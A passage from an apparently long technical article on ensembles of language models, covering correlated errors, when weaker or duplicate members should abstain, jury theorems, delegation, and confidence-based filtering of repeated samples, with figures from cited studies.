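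Pairs of open models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that deserved rejection. Same-family pairs averaged 0.48 on items that deserved rejection, but after adjustment for ability and task, the difference was too uncertain to show which kind of pair was more correlated. In *SynthAVE*, the ordinary correlation was higher within families (0.53) than across them (0.34). Model family doesn't reliably predict the correlation, so designers have to measure it in the actual group.

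Repeated votes from one model were nearly identical, with a median latent correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three was hardly better than a single vote. However, these models had to answer with a single word. When five of them could reason step by step about factual claims, the correlation fell to 0.80. This may partly explain why repeated sampling works better for long mathematical reasoning.

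Reasoning lowered the estimated correlation between different models in all four tasks for eleven open models, but made no clear difference for the eight larger models. In Kohli's panel, step-by-step reasoning raised the mean correlation from 0.391 to 0.456.

Li and Hai then tested whether knowing the correlations leads to better decisions. They formed committees of three to nine members and varied how many approvals an item needed. The loss was the share of good items rejected plus the share of bad items accepted, with the latter multiplied by a weight between 0.25 and 4 to reflect its relative cost. The researchers fitted their models on half the items and measured the loss on the other half. With losses multiplied by 100, the averages were:

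| How the committee chose its threshold | Loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Based on costs, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Based on costs and measured correlations | 50.77 |

Taking account of costs reduced the loss by 7.75, and modelling the correlations reduced it by another 1.73, so costs accounted for 82% of the improvement. The correlations were more useful for predicting the loss, where including them raised the share of variation explained from 84% under independence to 97%. A designer with little time should therefore get the costs right before modelling the correlations in detail (see "Quorums, voting thresholds and dissenting or hostile members").

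### The error floor for large committees

Under independence, a majority of enough competent members is almost never wrong. Correlation puts a limit on this. In Li and Hai's simplest model, all members have the same competence p and the same latent correlation ρ. Each hidden score has a part that all members share and a part of its own. In a very large committee, the individual parts cancel out, but the shared part affects every vote in the same way. On questions where it pushes each member's chance of being right below one half, the majority is wrong. The probability of this is

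Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that function. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.58, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.842 and √0.58 is 0.762, which gives

Φ(−0.842 / 0.762) = Φ(−1.105) = 0.135.

An infinite committee would be wrong 13.5% of the time, compared with 20% for one member, so voting can remove only about a third of the errors. Most latent correlations between open models from different families were between 0.24 and 0.85. If each member is right 80% of the time, an infinite committee with correlations in this range would still be wrong about 4% to 18% of the time.

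The exact figure depends on the shared part following a bell curve. Fitting this statistical model to the geography models would give a floor of about 17%, below their true floor of 20%, which is the share of hard questions.

Real committees also gained little from size. When Li and Hai enlarged randomly chosen committees from 3 to 25 members, the loss of the majority vote fell by 21% for factual claims, 13% for code and 11% for truthfulness. In mathematics, where many of the small models did little better than chance, the loss rose by 3%.

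### Choosing the same wrong answer

A record of which questions each member got wrong doesn't show whether two members gave the same wrong answer. This matters when there are more than two options, because wrong votes spread over several options rarely outvote the right answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, with up to ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

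Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Newer and better models may therefore add less variety to an ensemble than a designer would hope. The random baseline is too low, though, because question writers usually include at least one tempting wrong option, which could attract even models that have nothing else in common.

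Shared errors made a majority vote less accurate in a test of Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with about 98% if the models' errors had been independent. The vote beat the models' average of 74.6% but not the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 90.5%.

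At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the authors conclude that the models collectively "know" the answer. This is weak evidence, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time. Some of the shared failures also had nothing to do with legal knowledge. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned a document that the models had not received, and one had an inconsistent answer option.

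### Where the measurements fail

Correlation is hard to interpret when members nearly always give the same vote. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily "buy" or "sell" calls on 24 large US-listed stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. When all three models voted, they unanimously chose "buy" more than 95% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three votes were worth 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as the average model, while a majority of three independent votes would have been right 64.9% of the time.

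If three programs printed "buy" every day, their errors would have a correlation of 1 because they would all be wrong whenever a stock fell, but this wouldn't show that they had made the same analytical mistake. If the designer looked only at stocks that fell, every program would always be wrong, and the correlation would be undefined because the errors wouldn't vary. Li and Hai, who measured good and bad items separately, had to leave out pairs in which either model approved or rejected more than 95% of the items. It therefore helps to report, alongside the correlations, how often each member gives each answer.

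Averages also hide rare failures. Suppose members err independently on 10% of ordinary questions but are all wrong on one topic that makes up 0.5% of all questions. The correlation is only about 0.04, yet a majority vote is always wrong on that topic, however many members take part. Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after 200 to 300 questions, but a test of 200 questions would miss this topic more than a third of the time. If a topic is rare but important, the designer has to write extra questions about it and analyse them separately.

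A correlation measured on one kind of question may not hold for another. Within MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.40 independent votes when the right answer was "neutral" but 1.85 when it was "contradiction". The ten votes in Hossain and colleagues' main panel were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes on one dataset and 2.9 on another. A group that handles several topics therefore needs to measure the correlation for each topic, and again whenever a member or the mix of questions changes.

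A designer can monitor some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, each must be wrong about the false one. The share of such cases is a guaranteed minimum for how often the models accept the same false claim. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

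## Who should abstain when errors are correlated

If members err independently and each has one vote, the least competent should be the first to abstain. When errors are correlated, it can be better for a strong member to abstain while weaker ones vote.

### A strong member that should abstain

Suppose two members are each right 80% of the time and always give the same answer, perhaps because they run on the same model. Two other members are each right 75% of the time and err independently of the pair and of each other. Each member has one vote, and a coin flip settles ties.

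When the pair is right, the group can fail only if both of the others are wrong, which has probability 0.0625 and leads to a tie. When the pair is wrong, the others can at best force a tie, which has probability 0.5625. If all four vote, the group's accuracy is

0.8 × (1 − 0.0625/2) + 0.2 × 0.5625/2 = 0.775 + 0.056 = 0.831.

If one member of the pair abstains, three independent votes remain:

0.8 × (1 − 0.0625) + 0.2 × 0.5625 = 0.750 + 0.113 = 0.863.

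If one of the 75% members abstains instead, the pair always outvotes the other 75% member, and accuracy falls to 80%. The table compares this with a group in which the two 80% members err independently.

| Who votes | 80% members err independently | 80% members always agree |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 87.1% | 83.1% |
| All but one 75% member | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| All but one 80% member | 86.3% | 86.3% |

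The best and worst choices swap when the correlation between the two strong members' errors reaches about 0.22. Kohli tested nine judges on four datasets, and the mean correlation between their errors was higher than that in every dataset. But the same cutoff may not apply there, because all the judges' errors were correlated, not just those of the two strongest.

Log-odds weights don't solve the problem if the designer calculates them from accuracy alone. The two copies then have a combined weight of 2.77, against 2.20 for the two 75% members, so the copies decide every question and accuracy is 80%, lower than under an equal vote. The designer has to split one member's weight between the copies, which brings accuracy back to 86.3%.

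### Confident members with a shared source

A confidence gate can fail in a similar way. Suppose two confident members rely on the same source, so both are right on 90% of questions and both are wrong on the rest. Three less confident members are each right 70% of the time, independently and on every kind of question. If the gate admits only the confident pair, the group is right 90% of the time.

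If all five vote, a correct pair needs only one supporter, and a wrong pair loses only if all three of the others are right:

0.9 × (1 − 0.3³) + 0.1 × 0.7³ = 0.876 + 0.034 = 0.910.

Letting everyone vote raises overall accuracy by just one percentage point, but it changes which questions are answered wrongly. Accuracy rises from 0 to 34% on the questions where the confident pair fails and falls from 100% to 97.3% on the others. If failures of the shared source are especially harmful, letting everyone vote is much more valuable than one would judge from the average gain. If the pair were right on more than 92.7% of questions, the gate would have the higher average accuracy.

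Here, neither copy should abstain. If one did, the other would have one vote against three, and accuracy would fall to 84.7%. The second copy's vote adds no new information, but it brings the source closer to its ideal weight, since a 90% source deserves 2.6 times the weight of a 70% member. In the first example, the 80% source deserved only 1.3 times the weight of a 75% member, so two votes were too many.

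### Where the pivotal argument fails

According to the pivotal argument for abstention, a less-informed member's vote matters mostly when it overturns the choice of better-informed members. That is a good reason to abstain if their votes are separate pieces of evidence. But if their votes all come from one source, they are only as strong as that source, however many there are.

In the second example, the three less confident members change the outcome only when they all oppose the pair. If the confident members erred independently, their agreement would give odds of 9 × 9 = 81 to 1 in favor of their answer. Three opposing votes from members who are right 70% of the time give odds of about 12.7 to 1 the other way, so overruling the pair would be right only 14% of the time. If the pair share a source, their agreement gives odds of only 9 to 1, and overruling them is right 59% of the time.

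The same effect lowers McMurray's cutoff for voting. In the first example, a 75% member considers the votes of the two 80% members and the other 75% member. If these three members' errors are independent, the right answer leads by one vote with probability 0.40 and trails by one with probability 0.11. The cutoff odds are 0.40/0.11 = 3.6, so only a member with at least 78% accuracy should vote. If the two 80% members always agree, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.15, and the cutoff falls to 57%.

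The formula doesn't apply to a copy, because it assumes that a member's chance of being right doesn't depend on how the others voted. In the first example, the second copy changes the result only when both 75% members oppose the copies' shared answer. In those cases the shared answer is right just 31% of the time, so the copy's overall accuracy of 80% doesn't determine whether its vote helps.

### The information a member adds

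The designer therefore has to ask how much a member's answer adds to the answers already counted. *Mutual information* measures this as a reduction in uncertainty. With two equally likely answers, there is one bit of uncertainty before anyone votes. Voting alone, a member that is right 80% of the time removes 0.28 bits, and one that is right 75% of the time removes 0.19. Once the 80% member has voted, an exact copy of it adds nothing, while an independent 75% member still adds 0.12 bits.

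A member's contribution may not show up in the group's accuracy until another member joins. Adding a member who is right 75% of the time to one who is right 80% of the time doesn't improve the group's answers, because the group should follow the stronger member whenever the two disagree. Adding a second 75% member raises accuracy to 86.3%. A designer who adds members one at a time and stops when accuracy stops rising would never reach the three-member group.

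Turkmen and colleagues proved that the information a new member adds equals

information about the answer − overlap with the other votes + dependence between the errors.

This form holds if errors are equally likely whichever answer is right; otherwise it needs a correction. For the copy of a member that is right 80% of the time, it gives 0.28 − 1 + 0.72 = 0. The last term has a plus sign because a known pattern in the errors can help a designer interpret the votes. For instance, if a weak member makes every mistake that a strong one makes, the strong one is right whenever they disagree.

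Their selection method has four steps:

1. All candidate models answer a set of labelled questions.
2. The designer picks the model whose answers give the most information about the right ones.
3. The designer keeps adding the model that contributes the most information beyond the models already chosen, until the budget runs out.
4. For a new question, a program looks up how the chosen models voted, finds the labelled questions with the same pattern of votes, and gives the answer that was right more often.

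The method is *greedy*, meaning it makes the best choice at each step without checking every group, so it may miss the best group. Turkmen and colleagues tested it with 12 models on medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and 13 models on general knowledge questions (MMLU), all converted to true-or-false form. They used 80% of the questions to estimate the information and the rest to measure errors. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for an equal vote among the most accurate models, a vote among them with log-odds weights, and the greedy method.

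| Models used | MedMCQA, equal vote | MedMCQA, weighted | MedMCQA, greedy | MMLU, equal vote | MMLU, weighted | MMLU, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 16.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 16.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| 7 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.3 |
| 9 | 18.1 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 15.1 |
| All | 18.9 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.1 | 17.1 |

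On the medical questions, the five most accurate models were hardly better together than the best one alone. Four of the five came from OpenAI, and the latent correlations were about 0.7–0.8 within model families and 0.4–0.5 between them. In one set of runs, the greedy method started with GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then skipped GPT-4o (80.4% accurate) and GPT-4.1-mini (77.7%) in favour of Qwen3-235B (77.4%), Kimi K2 (76.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (72.9%).

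The advantage of 0.7 percentage points with five models is small. Error rates varied by about 0.8 points between test runs, but the comparison is more reliable than that spread suggests because both methods were tested on the same questions. The greedy groups always used the lookup in step 4, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would do better in an ordinary vote. The benefit of leaving models out is clearer. With all 12 models, the lookup got 18.8% of the medical questions wrong, 2.5 points more than with the five that the greedy method chose.

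Part of that difference comes from the lookup, because 12 models can produce 4,096 patterns of votes and many of these are too rare to estimate from fewer than 7,000 questions. But the error rate of an equal vote, which requires no estimates, also rose from 17.0% with five models to 18.9% with all 12. On a third dataset, of film reviews, the models were right 91–96% of the time with a mean latent correlation of 0.90, and the choice of method made almost no difference.

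Choosing models only because they disagree with one another is a mistake. Turkmen and colleagues also tested a rule that rewards information about the answer and penalises overlap, but ignores the dependence between errors. It chose GPT-5-chat first, then Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-nano, the two least accurate of the 12 models. An equal vote among five models chosen this way gave the wrong answer 22.0% of the time. Two accurate models will agree on many questions because both are right, so a rule that penalises all agreement favours models that are often wrong.

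### Jury theorems for correlated votes

The theory of correlated juries shows how much a group can still achieve when its members' errors overlap. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, present a theorem that Krishna Ladha proved in 1992. If members are right more than half the time on average, the majority is right with probability at least

d² / (σ² + d²),

where d is the expected number of right votes minus half the group size, and σ² is the variance of the number of right votes. Positive correlations increase this variance and so weaken the guarantee.

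When members are equally competent, the guaranteed minimum accuracy of a majority vote depends only on their competence and the effective number of votes. For nine members who are each 80% accurate, this minimum is 84% if they are independent, but 55% if their correlation is 0.391, as in Kohli's panel on MNLI. The bound is cautious, since nine independent members would be right 98% of the time. We therefore can't conclude from the 55% minimum that voting is better than relying on one member, who is right 80% of the time.

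Negatively correlated errors help a group's accuracy. Arrhenius and Markström describe a group in which a bare majority is right every time. With three members, each is right only two-thirds of the time, but the majority vote is always right. If the members erred independently, the vote would be right 74% of the time. Braha and de Aguiar (2026) note in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* that Ladha found negative dependence between groups of voters can raise accuracy even when some voters are poorly informed. This supports keeping a weak member whose mistakes fall on different questions from the others'.

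Lundberg (2017) explains that Condorcet's conclusion about large groups still holds when votes are correlated, if the average correlation approaches zero as the group grows. That could happen among people who share information only with a few neighbours. It is less likely when a designer keeps drawing models from the same pool, because the average correlation then stays roughly the same. Kaniovski (2008) proved that adding members to a positively correlated jury can lower its accuracy until the jury reaches a certain size, after which more members help.

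*Opinion-leader models* represent the shared source directly. In the version Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced in 1989, each member copies a leader's answer with probability π and otherwise relies on its own judgement. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the leader and the members are equally competent, the correlation between any two members' votes is π². A correlation of 0.391 therefore corresponds to each member copying the leader on about 63% of questions.

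When the leader is wrong, a member with 80% accuracy answers correctly only if it ignores the leader and is right on its own, which has probability (1 − π) × 0.8. This probability falls below one half once π exceeds 0.375, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.14. A very large group is almost always right if the correlation is below 0.14, but is right only when the leader is if the correlation is higher. With a correlation of 0.391, nine members would be right 82% of the time, and adding many more would lower the group's accuracy to the leader's 80%. Real models don't have a single leader, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

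Karge also considered members with different competences. The covariance between two members' votes is then π² × c × (1 − c), where c is the leader's competence, so it doesn't depend on the members' own competence. In this model, having the least competent members abstain raises the average competence of those who vote but doesn't reduce the mistakes they copy. Reducing those mistakes requires members that rely less on the common source.

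Correlation can also come from members influencing one another before they vote. In simulations by Braha and de Aguiar, networks in which a few voters had very many connections produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks in which influence was mostly local.

### Delegation when competence changes with circumstances

An unsure member could delegate its vote instead of abstaining, but correlation makes it harder to choose a delegate. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* studies voters who must delegate before a public event, such as a misleading report, that makes some of them more reliable and others less so. The voters err independently once the event's outcome is fixed, but their errors are correlated across its two possible outcomes because the event affects many of them at once.

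In one example, two outcomes are equally likely. One voter is right 100% of the time under the first and 40% under the second, for an average of 70%. Everyone else is right 60% of the time under both. If they all delegate to the voter with the highest average, the group is right only 70% of the time, a loss like the one when 1,000 voters all delegated to one central voter. Correlation also makes the risk uneven, because the group is right only 40% of the time under the second outcome.

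A second example depends on the correlation between voters' errors. There are two equally likely outcomes. Half the voters are right 60% of the time under either outcome. The other half are right 30% of the time under the first outcome and 100% of the time under the second, for an average of 65%. If everyone votes, only 45% of votes are right on average under the first outcome, so a large group is almost always wrong in that case and is right about half the time overall. If each voter in the 65% half delegates to a different voter in the 60% half, a large group is almost always right under both outcomes.

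It would work just as well if the 65% half abstained, because the remaining voters would still have equal weight. The half with the higher average competence should therefore abstain. This improves accuracy only when the group is fairly large. With 25 voters in each half, accuracy is about 61% if everyone votes and 85% if the 65% half abstains. With five in each half, it is 68% either way.

The paper proposes three safer ways to delegate:

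- A voter delegates only to someone who is clearly better under every outcome. This is the safest rule, but there may be no such person.
- A voter may also choose someone who is much better under one outcome and only slightly worse under the other. If the gain is 20 percentage points, the loss is 10 and each type of delegate is equally likely, the expected gain is 5 points under both outcomes. The group could still become less accurate if too many votes end up with the same person.
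- Voters exchange information over several rounds to find a chain of delegations that leads to someone better under both outcomes. If only a limited number of voters can delegate directly to any one person, this also limits how many votes one person can collect.

All three rules require voters to know which of them are more accurate under each outcome, and the paper leaves open how they would learn this. A designer of a committee of models could learn it by testing members under different conditions, such as with and without a misleading document in the input, and comparing their accuracy in each. The paper's results are proofs and exact calculations, not tests on people or models.

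### When the weakest should still abstain

Even when errors are correlated, a vote can be more accurate if weaker members abstain. Suppose the two 60% partners make every mistake the 90% model makes, and on the remaining questions each is wrong one-third of the time, independently of the other. The partners then never correct the strong model, and they outvote it on one-ninth of the questions it gets right. An equal vote is right 80% of the time, compared with 90% if the partners abstain. If the partners also make their additional mistakes on the same questions as each other, the vote is right only 60% of the time.

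Even if a member's vote never helps, its disagreement can help the group judge when to withhold a decision. A selection method based on information may therefore include that member.

Weak members that copy one another can also lower a group's accuracy. Suppose four independent members with 80% accuracy vote with five members at 60%. If the five err independently, they barely affect the group's accuracy, which is 89.3% with them and 89.6% without them. If the five always agree, they outvote the other four on every question, and accuracy falls to 60%. Accuracy is highest, at 91.1%, when four of the five copies abstain and one votes, because its vote breaks ties between the stronger members.

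In a test on Colombian law by Manrique and colleagues, 15 models voting together did worse than the best one alone, which suggests that most of the group should have abstained. The paper concludes that improvements have to come from better models or from giving them reliable sources, not from consensus. That conclusion is too strong, because the reported vote included all 15 models, and a smaller group with less similar errors might have done better.

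The designer can test whether a weak member is useful by measuring its accuracy on labelled questions that the current group gets wrong. In the example with the confident pair, the three other members were right on 70% of those questions. The partners that repeat the strong model's mistakes are right on none of them. This test needs many questions, since a group with 90% accuracy makes only about 50 errors on 500 questions, and an accuracy measured on 50 questions has a typical sampling error of up to seven percentage points. The designer then has to compare the group's accuracy with and without the member, because the member could also overturn right answers.

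The table shows what to try first, before making that comparison.

| Member, compared with those already voting | Its errors mostly fall on other questions | Its errors mostly fall on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| At least as accurate | Vote | Abstain, unless the source it shares deserves more than one vote |
| Less accurate, but better than chance | Vote with a suitable weight; under an equal vote, vote only if the group's accuracy rises | Abstain |
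| One of several copies of a less accurate model | Let one copy vote, on the same terms as the row above | All copies abstain |
| No better than chance | Abstain | Abstain |

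## Abstention in voting among models and repeated samples

Repeated samples from one model have the same competence over a class of questions, so a designer can't say in advance which of them should abstain. On a single question, however, some samples are right and others wrong, and a program can look for signs of which ones are right before it counts the votes. When different models vote, the designer can also leave a model out or give it less weight.

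### Dropping low-confidence samples

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced a confidence gate for repeated samples, known as DeepConf. It uses the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens (words or parts of words) as it writes. The confidence at one position is

C = −(1/k) × [log P(1) + … + log P(k)],

where P(1) to P(k) are the probabilities of the k likeliest tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, C is 3.1. If they have 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, C is only 1.1. A high value therefore means that one token is far ahead of the rest.

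The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question many times, and the program records C at every position.
2. The program gives each sample one confidence score. This can be the average over the whole sample, the average over its last 2,048 tokens (*tail confidence*), or the average over its least confident stretches. The last option is meant to catch a single breakdown in the reasoning that an overall average would hide.
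3. Only the most confident 10% or 90% of samples vote. The others abstain.
4. Each remaining vote has a weight equal to the sample's confidence, and the answer with the largest total wins.

Fu and colleagues tested five open models on four mathematics competitions, and also tested three of them on graduate-level science questions. They drew 512 samples per question, so the 10% setting left about 51 votes. Liu, Liu and Ran later tried the same filter with 128 samples from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks (*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, 2026). The table shows the percentage of correct answers when tail confidence decides which samples vote.

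| Test | Samples | Plain majority | Keep 90% | Keep 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, average of 23 tests | 512 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 competition | 512 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 competition | 512 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 competition | 512 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 75.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 128 | 93.3 | 93.7 | 92.3 |
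| Liu and colleagues, MATH (harder mathematics) | 128 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, MMLU (science subjects) | 128 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 74.7 |

Each competition has 30 problems, so the 14-point gain for DeepSeek-8B comes from about four problems. The best-known result, a rise from 97.0% to 99.9% for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, amounts to less than one problem. Weighting the votes without dropping any left the average almost unchanged, at 83.2%, so nearly all the improvement came from the abstentions.

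### Fewer votes or better votes

A strict filter removes good samples along with bad ones. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample independently has a 55% chance of being right. A majority vote of 128 samples is then right 87% of the time, but a vote of 13 kept at random is right only 64% of the time. To get back to 87% with 13 samples, the filter has to choose ones that are right 65% of the time. Keeping a random 90% of the samples lowers the majority's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so a mild filter can do little harm even if its confidence signal is useless.

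Liu and colleagues blame the 10% setting's poor results on its small number of votes. That may be only part of the reason, because a model can also be most confident in its wrong answers. Fu and colleagues found this problem even with about 51 votes. When they scored each sample by its least confident stretch, Qwen3-8B's best result on AIME 2025 was 82.7% with 90% of samples kept, 79.5% with half and 77.9% with a tenth. DeepSeek-8B's results on HMMT 2025 instead improved as fewer samples were kept, from 69.9% to 73.4% and then 79.0%. Liu and colleagues don't report a vote among 13 random samples, which would have shown how much of the loss in their smaller test was due to the number of votes.

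Designers can use labelled questions to choose how strict the filter should be. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) did this with 160 votes per question, choosing between all samples, half, a quarter and only the most confident one. Filtering added about half a percentage point in three of four pools of samples, and nothing in the pool whose errors were most correlated. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), the best version of DeepConf completed 43.8% of tasks on one web-browsing benchmark with ten samples per step, compared with 43.2% for a majority vote. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reported results more favourable to filtering. Its own method, which uses how confidence changes during a sample, beat majority voting by 5.4% but tail confidence with the 10% filter by only 1.7%, so the filter must have helped.

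The stronger argument for DeepConf is that it saves computation. In a second version, the model first completes 16 samples, which set a confidence threshold. The program then cuts off any later sample as soon as confidence over a stretch of its reasoning falls below the threshold, and stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. In 12 combinations of model and competition, the strict setting used 44–85% fewer tokens than a majority vote with 512 samples, with accuracy changes ranging from −0.9 to +7.8 points. A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, lost 4.4 points on AIME 2025.

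Part of this saving doesn't depend on abstention. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, cutting off weak samples reduced the total from 200 million tokens to 140 million, and stopping once the vote was nearly unanimous reduced it to 66 million.

### Testing a sample by restarting it

A filter on repeated samples has to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Confidence can correlate with accuracy across a benchmark just because it is higher on easy questions, which doesn't help in choosing between samples. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how often a right sample scored higher than a wrong one on the same problem, where chance would give 50%. With tail confidence as the score, the rate was 57% for GPT-OSS-120B on olympiad science problems. For Ministral3-14B, it was only 35–42% on each of four benchmarks,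 so a strict filter would tend to keep the wrong samples.

Their alternative, *prefix consistency*, cuts off each chain of reasoning three-quarters of the way through and has the model finish it again. An answer that comes up both times gets more weight than one that comes up once. On the olympiad problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated a right answer 66% of the time and a wrong one 22%, and the signal ranked right samples above wrong ones 72% of the time. It was the best signal tested in 15 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

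The signal can rescue a right answer that is in the minority. With two possible answers and many samples, the right one wins if

share of right samples × 0.66 > share of wrong samples × 0.22,

which requires only about 25% of the samples to be right, rather than 50%. That is optimistic for hard problems, because models repeat right answers less reliably on them. Restarting also costs extra tokens, but the method still needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than majority voting to reach about the same accuracy. It doesn't need token probabilities, although the model does have to be able to continue from a partial answer.

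### Delegation between groups of samples

Groups whose samples disagree can also pass their votes on. Sakai and colleagues drew 128 samples per question from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer. If all eight samples agree, the group keeps its whole vote. The more they disagree, the more of its vote the group gives to other groups, favouring those with similar written reasoning. Those groups keep part of what they receive and pass on the rest, until all of the votes have been assigned to answers.

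On 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, delegation was right 42.2% of the time, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote among the 16 groups. On the 8,099 questions where fewer than 12 of the 16 groups agreed on an answer, delegation corrected the majority 366 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 185 times. The gain may be overstated, because the comparison counted every tied vote as wrong. A plain count of all 128 samples would have been a fairer baseline.

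Sakai and colleagues also worked out when the minority wins. Suppose k groups support answer A and m support B. The groups on each side keep an average share α of their votes, and a fraction λ of what they give away goes to the other side. B then wins if

(k + m) × [λ_A(1 − α_A)/α_A − λ_B(1 − α_B)/α_B] > k − m.

In one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The majority kept 29% of its votes and sent 53% of the rest to the right answer, while the minority kept 33% and sent 48% to the wrong one, so the right answer won. A 12–4 majority can't lose if its groups keep at least two-thirds of their votes.

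The rule does not measure whether an answer is correct. On an engineering question, seven groups backed the right answer and seven backed a wrong one, and the wrong answer won because its samples were more consistent. Delegation therefore fails when a model is consistently wrong, just as a confidence gate does.

### Weighting different models without labels

Weighting votes by accuracy makes little difference when the voters are repeated samples. In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026), it changed the results of such votes by −0.7 to +1.8 points, but added 4.4 points on average when the voters were different prompts whose accuracies varied widely. These figures are probably too high, because the weights came from the same questions used to score the weighted votes.

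For groups of different models, Ai and colleagues used unlabelled answers to estimate each model's competence, which their optimal weights require. They counted how often each answer from one model occurred with each answer from another. These counts let them predict one model's answer from another's without asking the models to state predictions.

*Inverse surprising popularity* uses these predictions directly. For each answer, it subtracts from the number of votes the number expected if every other model had given a different answer than it did. The answer with the largest difference wins. In the paper's example, two members are always right and two answer by coin toss. A majority vote is right 87.5% of the time because the coin-tossers sometimes force a tie. The new rule is always right because it chooses the answer given by the pair that agrees on every question.

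However, the rule would do the same if the first two members were copies of a single model that guesses, because they would still always agree and the unlabelled answers would look no different. The method therefore relies on the members being independent, or at least on their errors overlapping less than their right answers do.

In their experiments, they used this rule's results as a provisional answer key to estimate each model's accuracy and optimal weight. The tasks were predicting which of two responses people prefer (UltraFeedback), answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU), and predicting which women would drop out of a maternal health programme (ARMMAN). The table compares a group of four fairly strong models with a group of eight that adds a weaker model from each of the same four families. The best single model is the best of the four fairly strong models.

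| Task | Best single model | Four, equal vote | Four, weighted | Eight, equal vote | Eight, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 73.1% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 70.2% | 72.4% |
| MMLU | 91.0% | 89.3% | 90.4% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| ARMMAN | 85.3% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 84.4% | 84.9% |

Weighting beat the equal vote every time, but on MMLU the best single model still beat the weighted vote. On two of the three tasks, leaving out the four weaker models and giving the other four equal votes worked better than weighting all eight. With ideal weights and independent errors, the weaker models could not have lowered accuracy, so either the estimated weights were inaccurate or the errors were correlated.

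### When a second or third model helps

Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, examined when a weaker model should vote beside a stronger one. Let r be the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right, and d the share that only the stronger one gets right. The difference d − r is the gap between their accuracies, so the weaker model always has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. If the vote corrects a fraction α of the first kind and spoils a fraction γ of the second, adding the weaker model helps when

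α × r > γ × d,

ignoring the rare questions on which the combined vote changes the result although both models were right or both were wrong.

The vote can favour corrections because each model answers 24 times. When the stronger model is uncertain, its samples are split, so a few votes from the other model can change the result, but they have no effect when the stronger model's samples mostly agree.

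Ali tested all 45 pairs of ten open models on 3,000 graduate-level science questions. With equal weights, adding the weaker model lowered accuracy by 0.77 points on average. When Ali chose each pair's weights on 40% of the questions and tested them on the rest, accuracy rose by 0.51 points. The two best models scored 69.0% and 67.9% alone, and 70.8% together with equal weights.

The second model was less useful on 98 digital forensics tasks, which involved investigating disk images and network recordings. In 35 of the 45 pairs, no weight that Ali tried improved on the stronger model, so the weaker one should have abstained. The best model was right 31.1% of the time and its partner 22.4%. An equal vote gave 30.6%. Giving the partner between a twelfth and a sixth of the best model's weight gave 32.7%, but that improvement depends on only two questions.

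Adding a third model to the strongest ones helped almost not at all, because it mostly got the same questions right as the second model. On the science questions, the largest gain from combining three models was 3.7 points, from 49.5% for the group's best member to 53.2% for the group. That was still far below the 69.0% that the best model scored on its own.

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) also found that only 4.7% of 1,540 three-model groups gained from majority voting on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

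### Cut-off and missing answers

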